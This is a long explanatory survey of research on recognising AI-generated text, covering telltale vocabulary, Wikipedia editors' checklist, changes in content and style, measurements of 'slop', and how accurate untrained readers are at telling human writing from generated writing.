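The two measures mean different things to a person reading one abstract. In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as the earlier trend would have produced, so the word was strong evidence that a model had written or edited the text. The number of extra abstracts containing "potential" was much larger, but the word was already common, so finding it in a given abstract is weak evidence.

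Vocabulary also changes for ordinary reasons, so the researchers used the pandemic for comparison. By their criteria, 190 words were unusually frequent in 2021, almost all of them related to subject matter, such as "respiratory". In 2024 there were 454, of which 379 were style words, and two thirds of those style words were verbs.

Measuring groups of words together gives a minimum estimate of the share of abstracts processed with a model. The estimate was 13.4% using ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", and 13.6% using a separate set of 291 rarer words. The true share was probably higher, because an abstract with none of these words adds nothing to the estimate. The estimate covers only abstracts, which are the part of a paper that authors are most likely to polish with a model.

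The estimate was about 5% for Britain and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Kobak and colleagues point out that this difference may not reflect how many authors use models, since native speakers may be better at noticing and deleting the strange words.

A difference that is clear across a large collection of texts can be of little use for judging a single one. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), generated scientific texts had more negations and adverbial clauses, while human ones had more conjunctions and dates. Given one random text of each kind, a statistical model built on such features would tell which was which only about 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. Scientific prose is already formal and full of nouns, which may make a language model's style harder to notice.

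### Wikipedia's checklist

The Wikipedia guide is probably the most detailed working list of these marks. Its editors wrote it for encyclopedia articles and talk pages, and added warnings to many entries. The table shows a selection from the guide as it stood in mid-2026.

| Sign | Typical form | The editors' caution |
|---|---|---|
| Overused words | "Tapestry", "vibrant", "underscore" | One or two may be coincidence, and some have literal meanings |
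| Inflated praise | "Nestled in the heart of", "rich cultural heritage" | People write advertisements too, and newer models are subtler |
| Negative parallelism | "Not just X, but Y" | Common in human articles that debunk myths |
| Em dashes | In place of commas, brackets or colons | Useful only alongside other signs |
| Curly quotation marks | Curly and straight marks in one text | Word and Apple's systems insert them, and Gemini and Claude usually don't |
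| Heavy bold type | Every key phrase in bold | Some newer models have instructions to avoid it |
| Tracking tag in a link | ChatGPT's name at the end of the address | Shows that ChatGPT supplied the link, but someone else may have written the text |

According to the list, generated text also tends to replace "is" with "serves as" or "stands as", and "has" with "boasts" or "features". The editors cite a study of academic writing, in which "is" and "are" became more than 10% rarer in 2023 after changing little for years.

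Leftovers from a chatbot conversation are much stronger evidence of AI use than any feature of style. They include "I hope this helps", an unfilled blank for a name, and a note that the model's knowledge stops at a certain date.

The editors also list signs that don't work. They reject formal or "fancy" prose as a clue because models overuse particular words, not difficult words in general, and perfect grammar because many people write well. They also reject blandness, missing sources and, on their own, transition words such as "consequently".

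Grammar and punctuation nevertheless appeared in a quarter of the explanations that Russell and colleagues collected. The two positions are compatible if a small error is some evidence of a human writer but error-free text is hardly any evidence of a model.

The guide also warns people who clean up articles that surface marks are only symptoms of problems such as invented sources or unsupported claims, and that removing the marks without fixing the problems makes the text harder to detect.

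### Marks that have faded or moved

The guide groups overused words by when they were typical. For 2023 to mid-2024, the GPT-4 period, it lists 19, including "delve", "tapestry", "testament" and "intricate". For the following year, when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model, it lists 12. From mid-2025, with GPT-5, only four remain: "emphasizing", "enhance", "highlighting" and "showcasing". "Delve" became less common during 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. The later lists may be shorter partly because editors have had less time to study newer models.

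Some other well-known signs are now mainly useful for finding older AI text, such as the phrase "it's important to note", paragraphs that start with "In conclusion" and apologies from "an AI language model". Newer models asked for encyclopedia articles instead dwell on the media coverage a subject has received, often naming the outlets in the text.

The web as a whole shows a similar shift. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 490,000 English-language pages in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study. The table shows how often four marks appeared per 10,000 words on pages published since ChatGPT's release.

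| Mark | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Commas before the last item of a list | 34.0 | 51.1 | 55.5 |
| 27 words and phrases typical of AI | 11.9 | 28.2 | 26.0 |
| Negative parallelism | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Words typical of AI text and negative parallelism became slightly less common in 2026, although the share of pages that a detector flagged as AI-written kept rising. Newer models may use these patterns less, and people may also have started to avoid them for fear of being accused of using AI.

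At the 2026 rate, an 800-word page contains on average about two of the words typical of AI text, so finding a couple is not unusual. The list includes ordinary words such as "key" and "significant", and the average was already about one in early 2023, before generated text had spread far. Negative parallelism occurs about once in 4,000 words, so several instances in a short article are more unusual than several of the listed words.

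The experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study, which used models from 2024, saw em dashes as a sign of human writing. By 2026, the em dash was among the best-known signs of AI writing, and its frequency on the web had roughly doubled in three years. Meanwhile, OpenAI had tried to make GPT-5.1 use fewer em dashes. A reader who always treated them as a sign of human writing, or always as a sign of AI writing, would have been wrong at some point.

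Models also differ from one another at any given time. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compares human peer reviews of scientific papers with reviews by 12 models. On a scale that estimates the years of schooling needed to follow a text, the human reviews scored 13.1, Claude Haiku 4.5's scored 13.7 and Llama 3.3's scored 25.4. Long, heavy sentences would therefore help readers identify Llama's reviews but not Claude's. Review length was a more consistent difference. Human reviews averaged 155 words, while the models' averages ranged from 194 to 516.

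### People who pick up the model's words

The marks become less useful if people start to write and talk like models. Yakura and colleagues examined hundreds of thousands of hours of podcasts and academic talks, and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", rose abruptly in spontaneous speech after its release. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes their work and concludes that a rise in such words in writing comes both from text that a model drafted or edited and from text by people whose own vocabulary has shifted.

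Kobak and colleagues accept that their method can't separate direct use of chatbots from chatbots' influence on people's own writing, but they expect the influence to be much smaller and slower. The size of the 2024 jump supports them, since few words spread that quickly from person to person. But the balance may change as people spend more years reading generated text, and people who say "delve" in recorded conversations are probably choosing the word themselves.

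### How the clues mislead

Experienced readers also misjudge these clues. When readers in Russell and colleagues' study mistook a human-written article for AI-generated text, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary. Typically, the journalist had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial".

One of the five readers relied on such words more than the others did and had never used Claude. This reader caught 96.7% of the articles generated by GPT-4o but 80% of those generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which overuses a different set of words. The reader's false positive rate rose from zero with GPT-4o to 30% with Claude.

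Another reader made the opposite mistake, taking o1-Pro's frequent contractions, slang, and words like "just" and "actually" as proof of a human writer. This reader mentioned formality in none of their explanations for the Claude and paraphrased articles, but in 66.7% of those for the o1-Pro articles and 83.3% of those for the humanized ones. They caught 16.7% of the o1-Pro articles and none of the humanized ones, after catching at least 86.7% in each earlier round. Informal writing is poor evidence of a human author because users can easily ask a model for it.

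Comparing a text with the same writer's earlier work avoids some of these errors. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compares researchers' use of 12 marker words in their 2023 to 2025 publications with their own use in 2019 to 2022, so someone who has always favored "crucial" does not look suspicious. The method still misses writers who edit out the marker words, and it can flag writers whose vocabulary changed for other reasons. The Wikipedia editors recommend a similar check on contributors. They treat a sudden change in style as a sign of AI use, and a style that has stayed the same since before ChatGPT's release as evidence against AI use, even if it is full of bold type and lists.

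## Reading the substance: detail, variety and originality

A writer who knows the signs of machine style can delete "crucial" and break up lists of three in a few minutes. Adding facts missing from the draft takes longer, because someone has to find them. The content may therefore still suggest that a model wrote the text when the wording no longer does.

*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, by Yuxia Wang and colleagues, makes the broadest comparison of content, covering 16 collections of texts in nine languages, from Chinese school essays to Kazakh Wikipedia articles. Nineteen native speakers who study or work with language models judged which texts were written by humans, mostly from side-by-side pairs, and were right 87.6% of the time on average. They also described the differences they noticed, which the researchers condensed into five.

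### Five differences in nine languages

Human texts were more concrete, with more exact numbers, dates, places, names and sources. Russian journalists gave people's ages and named ordinary people whom the headline did not mention. Arabic newspaper articles included phone numbers and exchange rates, while the generated versions relied on phrases such as "Saudi Vision 2030". In an encyclopedia introduction to Hai Phong, Vietnam, GPT-4o praised the modern infrastructure and open investment policies, where a reader would expect population and geography.

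Part of this gap comes from how the researchers produced the texts. For news, they usually gave the model little more than a headline, while the journalist had notes and witnesses. With so little information, a model can only stay vague or make details up. Someone who pastes their own notes into a chatbot will get back a text with real names and dates.

The generated texts also used fewer regional, cultural and religious expressions. Hindi journalists used idioms and Urdu words that the generated news lacked. People who summarised Arabic articles used religious expressions accurately, while the model kept to standard language. Only readers who know the culture can use this clue, and it doesn't help with texts that have little cultural content, such as one about network cables.

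Length, structure and feeling varied much more in the human texts. On Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, some people's answers were extremely short, others ran on without paragraphs, and some were rude, while the models' answers were orderly and helpful. School pupils wrote about anger, confusion and feeling lost, while the generated essays stayed neutral or cheerful. However, many people wrote the human texts and only one or two models wrote the rest, so some of the difference comes from the number of writers. A teacher can notice that twelve essays out of thirty have the same structure, but can tell little from the structure of a single essay.

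Generated texts also had bullet points and tidy paragraphs, while human ones were often a single block of text, though the researchers suspect that collecting and converting the human texts removed some of their layout. Generated texts in languages other than English sometimes contained stray English, and weaker models put Chinese or Korean into Japanese answers. In one set of Arabic news, however, journalists used occasional English terms and the model wrote only in Arabic.

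Other studies suggest that dates are a better clue than names. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) cites a comparison in which generated tweets contained fewer dates and web links than human tweets but more names of people. In scientific writing, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* found that human texts mentioned more dates and organisations, while texts that a model had improved contained more proper nouns of other kinds.

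Human writing isn't always more varied, either. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), human-written research abstracts resembled one another slightly more than generated ones did, perhaps because abstracts follow a convention. The human abstracts did vary most in length, with a standard deviation of 52 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 47 for generated abstracts and 21 for human abstracts that a model had rewritten.

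### Can a better prompt close the gaps?

A user can ask a model to drop many of these habits. To test how far that works, Wang and colleagues had their readers write new prompts to supply what was missing. These asked for specific details and references, ruled out bullet points and stock structures, and called for more variation in length and feeling. The same models wrote the texts again, and for six of the collections the readers judged sample by sample whether the gap had closed.

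| Collection | Judgements | Closed | Partly closed | Not closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh Wikipedia articles | 200 | 52.5% | 44.5% | 3% |
| Arabic tweets | 200 | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| Chinese school essays | 600 | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| Chinese government reports | 200 | 29.5% | 19% | 51.5% |
| Chinese answers on Zhihu | 200 | 16% | 35% | 49% |
| English summaries of peer reviews | 200 | 1% | 56.5% | 42.5% |

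Across all rows, the readers judged the gap closed in 32% of cases and partly closed in another 29%. They may have been generous because they were grading the results of their own team's prompts. They also disagreed, with two of the three essay readers each judging the gap closed in over 80 of 200 essays and the third in 45. The readers' accuracy at telling human from generated text fell to 72.5%, which is less subjective evidence that the gap narrowed.

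Detail was easiest to add, though some of it was false. The new Kazakh articles had more dates and names, but one attributed Stephen King's novel *It* to a prominent Kazakh author and invented a plot to match. In Arabic news, fake phone numbers such as 123456789 became a sign of generated text.

Models had more trouble with cultural nuance and variety. The Kazakh articles included local references only when the subject was Kazakhstan itself. The Arabic tweets expressed everyday feelings but tended to be optimistic, even about bad experiences. The summaries of peer reviews stayed about the same length, and many still opened with "Based on the reviews". This is probably because a model writes each text separately, without access to the others, so it has nothing to compare against when instructed to vary them.

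With the new prompts, readers also needed more articles to spot a pattern. An Italian reader had learned the models' formatting habits from two or three news articles. With the improved prompt, the same reader needed ten to twenty to notice that most articles began in one of a few ways, such as "The police" or "On that night".

### Quotations, stock names and safe choices

The experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' 2025 study often distrusted the quotations in generated articles. The prompt asked for quotations from relevant experts but supplied none, so the models usually had to invent them. One reader complained that "every expert speaks the same way" and that they all sounded like the article. Readers mentioned quotations in 33.8% of their correct explanations about paraphrased articles, often because every quotation had the same format and came at the end of its paragraph. Three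 speakers with the same voice are more suspicious than one polished speaker, since press offices write polished quotations too.

The invented experts also had similar names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet articles, but only one of the five readers noticed such names. They are easy to miss because both are common and neither looks odd in a single article. The clue also depended on the model, since o1-Pro tended to use the names of real people.

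AI-written fiction often reuses the same names and settings. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, had four current models write 20,000 stories from minimal prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Elias appeared in 26.5%, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%, and 51.2% had a lighthouse. Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. These prompts left everything to the model, but Hamilton and Mimno saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts.

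*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) compared several remedies for repeated character names across 20 models and 44,782 stories. When the prompt listed banned names, the models mostly overused other names instead, and the share of names that exist in civil registers fell by more than half. Keeping a running count of names across all the stories worked much better, cutting the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. Someone who asks a chatbot for one story has no such count, so stock names are likely to persist even if the names themselves change.

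Experienced readers also found generated articles safe, with few jokes or surprises. One praised a human article for calling something "catnip for a certain type of Reddit user", while an attempt at inventive phrasing by o1-Pro described penguins that "stand on their own flippers". Readers also complained that generated articles made a point and then explained what it meant. Similarly, the Chinese readers in Wang and colleagues' study said that generated school essays read more like lectures and left them nothing to think about.

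### A generic paragraph beside a specific one

The two news items below are inventions, including the town, the people and the sums of money.

| Line | Generic version | Specific version | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The closure of the town's historic swimming pool marks a significant change for the community. | Thornley Baths shut on Tuesday after an inspector found a crack in the boiler. | The generic line has no name, day or cause, and it comments on the event before describing it. |
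| 2 | For generations, residents of all ages have gathered there to swim, socialise and stay active. | It had 212 season-ticket holders and a Wednesday session that staff called the Soup, because nobody swam. | The generic line is true of nearly every pool. Somebody had to ask about the Soup. |
| 3 | "This pool has always been more than just a place to swim," said Sarah Thompson, a long-time resident. | "I've got forty quid on a card," said Maureen Pike, who had brought her towel. | Sarah Thompson talks like the article. Maureen Pike wants her money back. |
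| 4 | Officials cited rising costs and ageing infrastructure as key factors in the decision. | The repair would cost £184,000, according to a report for Thursday's council meeting. | The specific line gives a sum and a document in which to look it up. |
| 5 | As the town looks to the future, many hope that a new chapter will bring fresh opportunities. | The outdoor paddling pool, which has no heating, stays open until the 30th. | The generic version ends on a hope that nobody in particular holds. The specific one stops at a useful fact. |

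A quick test for generic writing is to change the subject. If the pool becomes a library and "swim" becomes "read", the generic version needs almost no other changes, but the specific version would need new reporting.

The example also shows why specific detail is a weak clue. The details in the specific version are invented, and a model will produce plenty like them if asked. Detail is much better evidence of human writing once somebody has checked it, though even true detail may come from notes that a person gave to a model. And a hurried council press officer could have written the generic version.

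### Plot, character and expert taste

Fiction has few facts to check, so its substance lies mostly in choices about plot, character and meaning. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a storytelling tool, reports that writers who had worked with models complained to Chakrabarty and colleagues in 2024 of repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable, moralising endings.

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) counted such habits in stories by people and by AI models. A model worked out a writing prompt from each of 10,272 human-written stories, and five recent models wrote stories from those prompts. One of the five, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then answered 304 questions about every story, including those it had written. Its answers agreed well with people's on a sample of 240 answers. The table shows some of the larger differences.

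| Feature of the story | Generated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion appears mainly as bodily sensation | 81% | 38% |
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |
| The narrator addresses the reader directly | 7% | 28% |

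Most of these habits are common among people too. Half of the human narrators explained their theme, so a reader who took that as proof of AI would misjudge many human writers. The features are more useful in combination. A program that used only narrative features, not style, scored 93.2 out of 100 at separating human from generated stories (on macro-F1, which averages performance on the two classes). Its score on Gemini's stories fell only from 95.5 to 93.9 after the researchers had clichés and overwrought passages rewritten. *StoryScope* did not test whether a person reading one story would notice these features.

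Studies with other methods have found related patterns. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) mapped who interacts with whom in over 1,200 stories and found that generated casts were more tightly knit, friendlier and less prone to conflict than those in human-written stories. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) found that, in English and German fiction, models wrote more than human authors about space that characters perceive and less about space in which they act. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) attributes the dullness of generated Chinese web fiction to rigid plot templates rather than word choice.

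Experts do not fully agree on what makes a story good. In another 2024 study, Chakrabarty and colleagues adapted a standard creativity test to short stories. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that agreement among the expert judges was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three language models also judged the stories, and their judgments had almost no correlation with the experts'.

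Experts mostly preferred human writing to ordinary chatbot prose. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programmes, competed with three models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors in a few hundred words. The writers then judged the excerpts blind and preferred the human one in 82.7% of cases. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works, continuing its training on those books, the judges preferred the AI excerpt in 62% of cases.

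A related paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, puts the median cost of fine-tuning at $81 per author. Clichés and similar features explained about 16% of the link between how machine-like an excerpt was and how much the experts disliked it before fine-tuning, and almost none of it afterwards. The experts' low opinion therefore applied largely to chatbots' default writing, which a motivated user can avoid cheaply.

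### Measuring slop

"Slop" is the popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from a model. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) collected definitions of the term from 19 specialists in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy, and reduced them to seven kinds of fault. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, decided whether each text was slop, and then highlighted and labelled the faulty passages.

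The table covers the 55 texts that all three read. The agreement score, which adjusts for how common each label is, is again 0 at chance and 1 when perfect.

| Fault | Meaning | Texts marked | Agreement | Predicted the slop label in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Content that doesn't serve the task | 69.1% | 0.24 | News |
| Density | Little substance for the length | 49.1% | 0.55 | News |
| Factuality | False or wrongly attributed claims | 30.9% | 0.75 | Answers |
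| Bias | A slanted view, or a missing one that the text needs | 32.7% | 0.73 | News |
| Structure | Repetition and templates | 74.5% | 0.15 | Answers |
| Coherence | Poor organisation | 50.9% | 0.51 | News |
| Tone | Wordy, unnatural or needlessly complex language | 70.9% | 0.24 | News |

Across the whole collection, all seven faults predicted the slop label, most strongly relevance, density and tone. One passage that all three editors marked as irrelevant described how Roman physicians treated injured gladiators. Texts with more highlighted stretches were also more likely to get the label, with a correlation of 0.63. But because the editors gave their overall verdict first, a bad first impression may have led them to look for faults.

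The editors hardly agreed on whether a text was slop overall. Agreement between pairs of editors ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 on the usual measure, and from 0.07 to 0.21 on the one in the table. They agreed more about where the problems were, with 64% to 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapping with another's. Two careful readers may therefore object to the same sentences but disagree about whether the whole text is slop.

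Shaib and colleagues point out that human writing can read as slop and that much generated writing doesn't. Their editors highlighted faults in human news articles as well. When asked to make the same judgement, GPT-5 labelled 8% of texts as slop, compared with about a third for the editors, and its agreement with them was no better than chance.

### Readers often prefer the generated text

The quality of a text is an unreliable sign of whether AI wrote it, because many readers prefer generated text. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, 131 lay judges consistently preferred the AI excerpts, including those from ordinary chatbots that the experts rejected. The lay judges mostly talked about flow, clarity and whether an excerpt was easy to follow, while the experts talked about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, and how devices such as imagery served the whole excerpt.

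Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found much the same division in five earlier datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 judges. One group of readers, mostly non-experts, valued readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, valued thematic development, rhetorical variety and how emotion changes through a story. Chatbots are good at writing readable prose, which suits the first group.

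Wang and colleagues also asked ten of their readers which texts they preferred, and report that readers tended to prefer human text when they could recognise it and generated text when they couldn't. The evidence for a preference for generated text is weaker than it sounds, because many of those readers may have been indifferent. They chose among one human text, two generated versions and "none", so a reader who picked one of the three texts at random would choose a generated one two thirds of the time. In the collections where readers had trouble telling the sources apart, they chose generated text in about two thirds of cases or more.

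It is also unclear why readers who recognised human text preferred it. They may have favoured it because a person wrote it, as the researchers suggest, or the human texts in those collections may have been both better and easier to identify.

Four readers compared human and generated answers to 100 emotional questions from Zhihu, about subjects such as divorce and depression. Three of them preferred the generated answers, even though people could draw on their own experience. One reason was that some of the human answers were mean.

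## How often untrained readers are right

Most people who have to judge whether a text is AI-generated have never practised the task and seldom write with language models. When such readers judge one text at a time, their average accuracy is usually between 50% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. A few experiments have found averages below 50% or above 75%.

### The early experiments

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested 780 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read five passages of roughly 100 words from one genre (stories, local news or recipes). Some passages were written by people and the rest by a single model. Readers got 57.9% right when the model was GPT-2 XL and 49.9% when it was GPT-3. The drop was largest for stories, from 62% to 48%.

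Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, studied short online self-descriptions from job profiles, dating profiles and Airbnb host profiles. They trained models on each kind and ran six experiments with 4,600 people and 7,600 profiles. In the three main experiments, readers were right 50% to 52% of the time. Readers of dating profiles who could earn money for accuracy reached 51.6%, and readers of job profiles who got immediate feedback reached 51.2%. No demographic group did better than the others. The other three experiments tested whether the researchers could make generated profiles more convincing, though later papers, including *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), sometimes apply the 50% to 52% range to all six.

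Readers did even worse with poetry. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, gave 1,634 non-expert readers ten poems each, some by well-known poets and some by ChatGPT. Readers were right in 46.6% of 16,340 judgements, which is too far below 50% to be luck with that many judgements. They must have noticed some difference between the two kinds of poem but mislabelled it. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler and easier to follow, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, has a much lower opinion of the AI poems, but people who don't know much poetry can still mistake bad AI poems for human ones.

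### Results from 2026

The most reliable recent estimate comes from Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*. They collected 9,164 judgements from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres, half written by people and half by language models. About 59% of the 7,943 judgements that passed quality checks were right. Each person contributed an average of 37 of these, compared with five in the study by Clark and colleagues.

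In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), Loth and colleagues collected 2,318 judgements of news fragments from 1,054 people and found no significant difference between the ratings of human and generated texts. But models wrote about 98% of the texts. If readers saw the two kinds in that proportion, only about 46 judgements were of human writing, probably too few to detect an ability equivalent to 55% accuracy. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The paper reports that everyone judged at least five texts, but 1,054 people doing so would have produced more than 5,000 judgements.

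*Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which uses data from the same website, reports that 504 people caught 58.4% of the AI content. Readers who took more than 34 seconds over a text did better than faster ones, at 56.4% against 47.8%. However, 2,355 of the 2,438 judgements were of machine-written text, so these figures mostly show how often people answered "machine". The slower readers may have been better at telling machine text from human text, or just more inclined to suspect a machine.

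The two papers also differ on whether people familiar with fake news do better. In *Can Humans Tell?*, people who said they knew a lot about fake news judged the source of a text more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35. In *Interrupting the Chain*, the same kind of familiarity made people more suspicious but had almost no relation to accuracy.

*Bot or not*, the preprint of a paper in *Judgment and Decision Making*, describes two experiments in which 905 adults read a human-written and an AI-generated short story and guessed the source of each. They did no better than chance. People who reported expertise with AI did somewhat better than the rest, but expertise in literature made no difference.

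The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that only four in ten participants correctly identified the chatbot's stories. Readers who lean towards answering "human" can identify only 40% of generated stories and still be right about half the time overall, which is about as often as if they had guessed.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that covered text, images and voices. Of the 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above 50%. That count depends on the margins of error, which Ramos calculated from the number of readers, ignoring how many texts each one judged. In one study, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy programme correctly classified 97% and 99% of personal statements, but this result doesn't count as clearly above 50% because there were only two readers. The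 review is good evidence that accuracy is usually modest, but many of its null results only mean that a study had few readers.

Lancaster University's *Text editions* describes a public quiz about hotel reviews with a much larger sample. By 20 July 2026 the quiz had 7,066 scored responses, averaging 9.71 out of 15, or 64.8%. In February the average was 60.7%, from 589 responses. Most of the new participants arrived after *The Guardian* featured the quiz in July, so the rise probably reflects who took it more than any improvement in the public's skill. People who choose to take such a quiz are also likely to be more interested in AI than the average reader.

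### Mistakes that readers share

Jakesch and colleagues found that readers were right about 50% of the time but agreed with one another slightly more often than they would have by guessing at random. The readers were therefore using some of the same cues, and those cues did not help them identify AI-generated text. When readers were asked to explain one of their judgements, about 40% of the explanations concerned content, 28% grammar and 24% tone.

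People don't always know why they decided something, so the researchers also measured features of the profiles and compared each one with readers' answers and with whether AI had actually written the profile.

| Feature of the profile | What readers took it for | What it really indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Generated (odds up 10.5%) | Generated (odds up 23%) |
| Repetition | Generated (odds up 8%) | Generated (odds up 47%) |
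| Grammatical mistakes | Generated (odds up 5%) | Human (odds of generated down 15%) |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | Generated | Human |
| First-person wording, mentions of family | Human | Neither |
| Greater length, spontaneous wording, a focus on the past | Human | Neither |

Nonsense and repetition were the only cues that led readers toward the right answer, and readers gave repetition much less weight than it deserved. A separate group of 1,300 workers marked which profiles were nonsensical or repetitive, without having to say who wrote them. One rule classified a profile as generated if at least a third of the workers who marked it found either fault. It was right 58.8% of the time. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that readers could have reached that accuracy by ignoring every other cue.

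That is a little optimistic for one person, because the rule pooled two or three workers per profile. A single worker marked 13.6% of the generated profiles as nonsensical and 12.7% as repetitive, compared with 9.6% and 7.1% of the human-written ones. Even if no profile received both marks, a reader relying on them alone would be right only about 55% of the time. So the false cues lowered readers' accuracy by a few percentage points, but the profiles did not contain many other useful cues.

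Shared mistakes are also predictable, so they can be exploited. Jakesch and colleagues trained programs to guess whether a reader would take a profile for human. The programs were right only about 58% of the time, but the researchers used them to put together a set of generated profiles with the features that readers trust. In three further experiments, readers judged 65.7% of these profiles to be human, compared with 51.6% of ordinary generated profiles and 51.7% of profiles written by people. For job profiles the figure reached 71%. The researchers call such text "more human than human". Producing it doesn't require a better model, since any model can mention a family, and a chatbot user can get much of the same effect by asking for a chatty tone and a few personal details.

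The four untrained readers in Russell and colleagues' study made similar mistakes with news and magazine articles. They treated any "fancy" or rare word as a sign of AI, not just the ones that models overuse. They also thought people were more likely than models to write grammatically, when the reverse is true. And they took any neutral tone as a sign of AI, although journalists are supposed to sound neutral. This was one reason they wrongly flagged about half of the human articles.

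Clark and colleagues labelled 150 explanations that readers of GPT-3's texts gave for their verdicts. Of the labels, 47% concerned form, such as spelling and style, and 25% concerned meaning. Some readers took formality, spelling mistakes and clarity as signs of a human writer, while others took them as signs of AI. One wrote that "usually AI has terrible grammer". Deena Weisberg, a psychologist at Villanova University and co-author of the short-story paper, also blames outdated assumptions. She told reporters that people underestimate what AI can do because they think creative writing needs lived experience.

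People can sometimes judge correctly even when their reasons are poor. In *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence*, Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could recognise AI-written answers to open questions in online questionnaires. Participants were right 76% of the time, but their reasons were much like the ones above. They associated emotion and punctuation errors with people, and facts, neutrality and a large vocabulary with AI. Some thought good structure was a sign of AI, while others thought the opposite. Some of these cues may have worked better on hurried questionnaire answers than on polished profiles.

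### Trust and overconfidence

Readers tend to answer "human" when they are unsure. In the GPT-3 experiment by Clark and colleagues, about two thirds of the answers were "human", although half of the texts were generated, and readers identified only a little over a third of the generated ones. Chein and colleagues found that readers correctly labelled 61% of human texts and 53% of AI texts. *TURING* reports a slight lean in the same direction. In Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), Jeff Hancock, a deception researcher and one of Jakesch's co-authors, attributed the habit to people being "trust-default", meaning they believe others unless something makes them doubt.

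Untrained readers don't always lean towards answering "human". Those in Russell and colleagues' study answered "generated" slightly more than half the time. *Confidence without consensus?* found that urologists recognised human research abstracts more often than AI ones, but it cites a nearly identical study of ear, nose and throat specialists in which human abstracts were more often mistaken for AI. Loth and colleagues found that one group of their readers distrusted nearly everything and another trusted nearly everything. Distrust may well become more common as people hear more about AI.

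Readers' confidence is a poor guide to who is right. In Russell and colleagues' study, untrained readers rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average and experienced readers rated theirs at 4.39, although the experienced readers' accuracy was more than 40 percentage points higher. Readers in Clark and colleagues' experiments chose "definitely" about half the time whether they were judging GPT-2's texts, where they had some skill at detection, or GPT-3's, where they had none.

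These errors matter outside experiments because people act on them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* looks at Amazon reviews in which customers accuse a book of being machine-written. It leaves open whether these customers actually recognised generated text. Milička and colleagues argue that false confidence can do harm, particularly in education, and that people judge their own ability better when they get feedback on their answers.

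### Kinds of text and their length

Accuracy varies widely from one kind of text to another.

| Kind of text | Right answers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open answers in online questionnaires | 76% | Lebrun and colleagues |
| Stories in Hungarian | 66% | Ramos |
| Hotel reviews | 64.8% | Lancaster University |
| General-interest passages | 60% | Chein and colleagues |
| Science passages | 54% | Chein and colleagues |
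| Restaurant reviews | 53.2% | Ramos |
| Online profiles | 50% to 52% | Jakesch and colleagues |
| Short stories | About 50% | *Bot or not* |
| Poems | 46.6% | Porter and Machery |

Most of the rows come from different experiments, with different models, prompts and readers, so their order is weak evidence of how genre affects accuracy. Stories appear at both 66% and 50%, and customer reviews at both 65% and 53%.

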